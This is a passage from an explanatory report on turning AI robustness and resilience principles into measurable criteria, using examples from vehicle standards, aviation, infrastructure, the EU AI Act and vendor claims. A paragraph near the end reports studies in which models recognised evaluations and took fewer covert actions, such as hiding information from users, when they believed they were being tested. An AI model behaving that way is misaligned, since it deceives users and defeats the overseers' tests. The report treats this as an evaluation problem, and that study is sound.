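Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, and an assessor independent of the developers looks for gaps in the argument, such as a missing claim about pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether a claim still holds. The company might set a limit of one encounter in 10,000 in which the shuttle first detects a pedestrian at less than 30 metres. If the rate is higher, the claim is false, even if the shuttle has never hit anyone. The company can discover this within weeks, long before it could learn anything from counting injuries. But UL 4600 doesn't set the threshold, so a developer with a lenient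 one and a well-organised argument could satisfy a careless assessor.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar reasoning to the AI components of road vehicles. Developers derive a component's requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then support them with evidence about data, training and testing. It builds on two older standards that roughly match NIST's two principles. ISO 26262 deals with faults, as resilience does, while ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but meet a situation they can't handle, which is mostly a matter of robustness. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves the numerical targets to the developer.

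### Why mileage alone rarely proves safety

Counting deaths on the road is a slow way to test whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND showed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years.

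Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the fleet must drive about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement, by the same kind of calculation as for the X-ray tool.

Mileage is more informative about common events than rare ones. Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. Although it comes from the operator, this is strong evidence about injuries. The same mileage provides only weak evidence about deaths, because a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would still have a 54% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

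However many miles the cars drive, the results apply only to the roads and weather they drove in, so a million miles in Phoenix are little evidence of safety in snow. After each major software update, the safety case also has to establish how many of the old miles still count, using evidence that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations that matter for safety.

### Aviation: a strict threshold without an agreed test

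European rules for large aeroplanes require failures with more severe consequences to be less likely. A catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in 10 million for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

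Nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by flying, because a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years without a failure. Engineers instead rely on measured failure rates for parts and on backups whose independence they can justify. For software, which doesn't wear out, they rely on a strict development process in which they trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test.

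Machine learning breaks that chain, because no line of code in a neural network corresponds to "recognise a runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to replace the missing links. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist a human crew or work alongside one. Applicants define the operational design domain of the machine-learning component, show that their data cover it, and check the trained model again once it runs on the aircraft's hardware. They must show separately that the model is stable when its inputs change slightly and that it copes with adverse conditions. The guidance assumes that the model stops learning before approval, so the version in service is the one the applicant tested.

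Even a good test score falls far short of the threshold. For example, a hypothetical camera system that recognises the runway correctly in 99.9% of images and examines ten images a second would make 36 errors an hour. Averaging over several images removes most isolated errors, but not those that persist while the sun is shining into the lens. The designer therefore has to add an independent check, such as a comparison with satellite positioning, or limit the system to a role in which an error is not catastrophic.

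Aviation has a scope, a metric, a threshold and a regulator that can ground aircraft, but no settled way to derive a failure rate per flight hour from a model's test results. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would turn much of its guidance into a formal means of compliance.

### Critical infrastructure

NIST has started adapting its framework for power, water, transport and similar services. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, describes a planned profile that would help operators state their requirements to developers and suppliers. It lists "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation" among the sector's needs and calls for stronger resistance to attacks. One of its eight examples is an optimisation system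 that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors.

The note contains no metrics or thresholds, which is normal at this stage, but Sheh and Stanley promise "measurable steps", so the finished profile may be more specific than the AI RMF. The project's page, NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, was last updated on the day of the note and has no later draft. NIST is inviting operators and suppliers to join a community that will comment on the work.

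An operator can already turn the demands into a criterion. Here is an invented example, including its figures, for an AI system that controls the pumps in a town's water network: "When testers disconnect the controller or freeze its sensor readings, the pumps return to a fixed schedule within ten seconds, pressure stays above 2 bar at every monitored point, and the control room receives an alarm within 30 seconds." Frozen readings are the harder test because the controller still receives values that look normal.

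Fail-safe operation is harder to define for a power grid than for the X-ray tool or a car. The tool can stop raising flags and a car can usually pull over, but shutting down a grid causes the emergency that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. The operator therefore has to specify which reduced service is safe and for how long. Deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, is easy to check but doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. A deterministic controller can make the same error every time, although testers will at least be able to reproduce it.

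Grid operators can also extend an older rule, the N-1 criterion, which resembles the aviation rule on single failures. Mandatory North American reliability standards require planners to show that the grid stays stable after losing any single major element, such as a line or a generator. A network with 500 such elements needs 500 simulations, while testing every pair would need another 124,750. An operator that adds an AI controller could treat it as one more element and simulate its failure both alone and combined with the loss of each other element, which adds only 501 cases. The combinations deserve priority because losing a major line puts the grid in a state that may not have appeared in the controller's training, so the two failures are likely to occur together.

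### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is making robustness a legal duty for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Providers must also protect their systems against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

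The EU AI Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and controlling the safety of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Article 15 largely does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates under separate laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws.

A provider defines the scope by stating the system's intended purpose. It must declare its accuracy metrics and tell users what level of robustness it tested. But neither "appropriate" nor NIST's "a variety of circumstances" sets a threshold. For credit scoring and infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system before sale. Authorities can investigate afterwards, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider can therefore break the law on robustness without having been able to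 know beforehand exactly how robust its system had to be.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU's *Official Journal* lists a standard for this purpose, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The draft on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2, and a separate one covers cybersecurity. Because the same standard has to cover both credit scoring and water pumps, it is more likely to specify how to choose and justify a threshold than to set one.

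The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In general, a private lender's system placed on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 should therefore put robustness criteria in the contract instead of relying on Article 15.

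### What makes translation easier

| Rule | Operating scope | Metric | Threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | The model's purpose | The bank chooses | The bank chooses | Internal or hired validators |
| Basel trading test | The bank's trading | Exceptions in 250 days | 5 and 10 | Bank supervisor |
| Financial services framework | The institution's use of AI | Mostly whether a process exists | None in the sampled objectives | The institution |
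| UN lane-keeping regulation | Specified roads and speeds | Collision in a defined manoeuvre | No collision above a set gap | Approval authority |
| UL 4600 | The developer's stated use | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | Independent assessor |
| European aircraft rules | Approved flight conditions | Failures per flight hour | One in a billion if catastrophic | Aviation authority |
| NIST infrastructure profile | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |
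| Article 15 | Intended purpose | The provider declares | "Appropriate" | Often the provider, then authorities |

The rules with firm numbers limit harm or physical behaviour, whatever technology the system uses, and those numbers do not come from general principles of trustworthy AI. The Basel and aviation thresholds are older than modern machine learning, and the braking formula would apply equally to a car without a neural network. A sector has to decide how much harm it will tolerate before it can test whether an AI system is "robust", and a sector that has already agreed on a limit can apply it to AI systems.

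Robustness is easier to test when the correct answer is known quickly and nobody disputes it. A trading desk knows its loss the same evening, and engineers can see immediately whether two cars collide on a test track. A lender waits a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Hospitals have three standard definitions of sepsis, and the same model's results differ depending on which is used.

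Sectors also differ in how much they control their operating conditions. A manufacturer can restrict lane keeping to motorways, but a bank cannot shield its customers from a recession, and a power grid has to work in all weather. Banks and grid operators therefore need to put more effort into resilience, because they will face conditions they could not test.

Finally, an authority that can refuse approval gives developers a reason to settle on a number. That power may partly result from the other features, because a regulator can more easily refuse a product when harm is visible and the measurement is undisputed. The X-ray tool has most of these advantages, including a narrow task, answers that doctors can confirm and a safe state that causes little disruption, while a bank's general-purpose assistant has almost none.

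## Judging a claim that a system meets the framework

A supplier that calls its product "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" may mean that its staff followed a risk management process, that someone matched its documents to the framework's subcategories, or that the product passed tests. A good process makes a good product more likely, but a buyer needs test results to know how the product performs. A company can follow a good process carefully and still sell a tool that misses a fifth of collapsed lungs on some images.

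A mapping, or crosswalk, is a table with the framework's subcategories in one column and the company's policies, or the clauses of another standard, in the next. It is useful for finding gaps, such as a subcategory that no policy covers, but suppliers sometimes treat it as evidence of capability. Data443, a software company, gives the example of a healthcare vendor that maps a library of preset rules to the *manage* function, and calls the result "direct evidence of incident response capability". The mapping shows that the rules exist, but evidence of capability would come from a drill that measured how long staff took to respond.

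NIST does not certify systems against the framework, and it states that it certifies no IT systems, products or modules. It does validate encryption modules after accredited private laboratories have tested them, and it publishes lists of those that conform, but the AI RMF has no such programme. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, also says that NIST issues no attestation for the framework. Yet Persona, an identity-verification company, defines "NIST certification" in its glossary to mean that a product "has been tested and aligns with" NIST standards.

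Private certificates exist. The RAI Institute, for example, describes a certification programme that incorporates the framework's concepts. A buyer who is shown a certificate should ask who issued it, whether it covers the company or the product, and which test the product could have failed.

### Six questions about the evidence

Suppose the vendor of the X-ray tool tells a second hospital: "Our tool is aligned with the NIST AI RMF. In independent hospital testing, it found 93% of collapsed lungs across five demanding conditions, well above the 85% benchmark." The percentages come from the first hospital's release test, and the vendor calculated them correctly.

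The buyer should start with the questions that could save the most work. For instance, if the vendor tested a different product from the one it sells, there is little point in checking the statistics.

1. Is the tested version the one on sale, with the same settings? The first hospital tested version 3.0. The vendor now sells version 3.2, which has a higher cut-off to reduce false flags. If nothing else has changed, a higher cut-off cannot find more collapsed lungs, so the new version would score 93% or less on the same images. The vendor can calculate the exact figure from the saved scores.
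2. Do the test conditions match the buyer's? The five conditions don't include portable machines, which produce 40% of the second hospital's images of collapsed lungs. The Playbook actions that EPIC reproduces include documenting how the test setting differs from the place of use. A vendor that follows the framework should be able to help the buyer write that document.
3. Did someone fix the thresholds before the test? The first hospital did, and its dated test plan proves it. But the vendor's word "benchmark" suggests a general standard, when 85% reflected one hospital's view of how many patients could wait. If the buyer needs 90%, only two of the five conditions pass, because the lower confidence bounds for the other three are between 0.87 and 0.89.
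4. Has the supplier reported all the results? The test plan lists six conditions and the statement covers five. The missing one is portable machines, on which the tool found 81% of cases and failed. Including it lowers the overall figure only from 93% to 91%, so the buyer needs the result for each condition. The buyer should also ask about other tests, including any that the vendor abandoned.
5. Were the testers independent? The first hospital ran the test and doesn't sell the tool, so the word is fair here, although the vendor chose which results to quote. Other suppliers may use "independent" for a separate team of their own employees. The buyer should ask who chose the images, who decided the right answers, who paid and who could have withheld the report.
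6. What happens if the system fails? The first hospital turned off the flags for portable images. If the second hospital did the same, the tool would find at most 93% of the remaining 60% of its cases, or 56% of all its collapsed lungs. The contract should let the buyer withdraw without penalty if the tool fails on the buyer's own portable images.

The vendor's figures are accurate, yet the tool might help little more than half of the patients the buyer had in mind.

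These questions belong in the call for bids, while suppliers still have a commercial reason to answer. Government buyers find this stage difficult. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, interviewed officials from five agencies and reports that their main challenges in buying AI include defining requirements and contract terms, early testing, and continuous evaluation.

### How claims go wrong

Checklists can record that someone completed a step without recording the result. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails,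 while NASA's own inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The article also reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed field shows only that someone entered an answer, but a patient would want to know what share of cancers the system misses.

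Tuning to the test makes a product look better than it is. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, optimised for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking in which people choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It reached second place. The public version later came 32nd. A buyer who asked about versions would have discovered the difference.

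Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported the same month that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the platform before the release. Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if nobody intends to mislead. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. A hospital that lets a vendor submit many versions to the same set of X-rays has the same problem, so it should keep its images secret and use new ones for each retest. OMB encourages agencies to check that developers have not trained a system on the test data, which can make the system look accurate while making it worse in real use.

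Narrowing the conditions can hide a failure, as it did when the vendor left out portable machines. Real cases are harder to judge because there may be a good reason for narrowing them. For example, the four-site study of Epic's second sepsis model openly excluded patients without an early blood count. A supplier that quoted the study's 60% sensitivity without mentioning this exclusion would give a buyer the wrong impression.

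Agencies have also changed which systems the federal safeguards cover. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. Veterans Affairs returned four AI uses to pre-deployment or retired them. FedScoop doesn't mention a failed test in any of these cases, and an office assistant may well not be high-impact. The rule is also meant to get agencies to withdraw systems that aren't ready. An auditor should compare each scope statement with the previous one and check whether a test result came between them.

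Some language models can recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this recognition also affected behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when their reasoning identified the situation as a test. A test that a model recognises can therefore underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use.

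The X-ray tool only classifies images, so this problem mainly concerns the hospital's scheduling agent. If every test patient is called "Test Patient 1" or has an impossible date of birth, the agent may behave differently than it would with real requests. The hospital can write test requests in the same format as ordinary ones and compare the results with an audited sample of live work. A supplier's report of how often its model mentions being in a test is useful, but the model may recognize tests more often than it mentions them.

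### What the framework counts for in law

The framework is voluntary, but a state can give it legal weight by referring to it. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as designing AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. An X-ray tool that merely performs badly does not break these prohibitions. For those who do break them, the act provides a defence if they discover the violation in one of four ways:

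- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-team testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

Law firms describe the fourth route differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes compliance with a framework as a condition for relying on an internal review, while DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as a separate ground of defence. The act's wording favours the first reading, because the defence begins with the defendant discovering a violation, and the fourth route ends with the words "an internal review process", which would serve no purpose if compliance were enough.

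The choice of reading largely determines whether the act rewards testing or paperwork. If compliance were a separate defence, a company could rely on its policies and mappings without ever having looked for a violation. The more natural reading gives companies a reason to test, because a company that finds a violation through red-teaming has a defence even if it follows no framework. Perfect documents alone provide no defence under this provision if the company has found no violation.

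Even on that reading, the internal review route favours paperwork. A court would have to decide what substantial compliance means for a framework that has no thresholds and lets its users choose which suggestions to follow. The easiest evidence to produce would be policies, minutes and mappings. An adviser quoted in SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* recommends that companies list their AI uses, align with the AI RMF and be ready to show due diligence, all of which a company could do without running a test.

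The defence also does not explicitly require a company to correct the violation. A separate provision gives the company 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to fix the problem and document the fix. Documentation gives only limited protection, though, because the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses, the system's known limitations and a description of its monitoring after release. An investigator could use these to check whether a well-documented process ever produced a result.

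Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a stricter version of the defence, which required a company to discover and cure a violation and otherwise comply with the AI RMF or a comparable framework. The act never took full effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, which Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises. The replacement removes the duties of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It instead provides for notices to consumers, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a right to human review where commercially reasonable. These duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027, although x.AI was challenging the law in court when the governor signed it.

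Developers in Colorado will have to tell their customers about a system's known limitations and any material updates, which would help answer the buyer's questions about versions and conditions. However, a vendor that has never tested its tool on portable machines has no known limitation to disclose about them, so the rule could favour the vendor that tests less. The law also largely excludes medical devices that the FDA regulates, so most of it would probably not apply to the X-ray tool.

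The federal memorandum sets stricter requirements, but only for agencies. OMB defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its impact and test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency without access to the model can query it and observe the outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. If it sends test data, it should not give the vendor the correct answers.

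None of these minimum practices mentions the AI RMF, so a supplier's alignment with the framework does not satisfy them. They also set no pass mark. An agency must have a plan to stop using a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is.

If a veterans' hospital used the X-ray tool, the tool would be presumed high-impact under the memorandum because it contributes to diagnosis. The hospital could argue that the flags only change the reading order and are not a principal basis for any diagnosis. It would have to put this in writing, and the department would have to publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The Department of Energy, for example, waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

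### Should the measures be fixed?

Those who want binding measures argue that a flexible rule lets suppliers choose a metric and a threshold that suit their products, and that the buyers with the least expertise, such as small hospitals, are the least able to object. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that without the federal safeguards, agencies lack ways to validate the performance of some of their riskiest tools. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO asked OMB for more guidance on performance metrics in a 2026 report on privacy, and experts GAO consulted said standardised metrics were lacking. Common measures would also let a buyer compare two products without repeating every test.

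Industry groups prefer voluntary standards, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argues are flexible enough to keep up with rapid technical change while still ensuring accountability. Its members would bear much of the cost of binding rules, but evidence supports the argument. For instance, Epic's second sepsis model at Michigan could have met a national minimum for AUROC despite its many false alerts. A minimum sensitivity makes sense for the X-ray tool but not for a chatbot that drafts letters. Public test sets also become less useful as developers optimise for them.

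The objection that measures go out of date is stronger against particular tests than against limits on harm. A fixed set of X-rays may be useless within two years, but a limit such as "no more than 150 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung wait in the ordinary queue" would still make sense if the vendor replaced the model. The limit must also suit the hospital where it applies, so a single national figure would be hard to justify.

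Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, takes a position between the two sides. Agencies need freedom to assess the risks of their own work, since a clinical tool can do different harm from a benefits system, but Langevin argues that the procedures for managing those risks should be consistent. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, supports the need for such procedures. It uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the governance tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures people can act on.

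A rule of this kind could specify what a claim of robustness or resilience must contain and let the supplier choose the numbers. The supplier would have to state the version tested, the conditions, the thresholds and when it set them, every result, who ran the test, and what happens after a failure. The same rule would work for the X-ray tool and a chatbot, and would not become obsolete when new models appear. A supplier could still choose a lenient threshold, but buyers could see it. Where the harm is severe and experts agree on how to measure it, a regulator could set a minimum threshold.

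Suppliers and agencies might not follow the rule even if it were binding. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI authorities. Someone would need to check a sample of claims against the raw test results each year and have the power to make suppliers withdraw unsupported claims.
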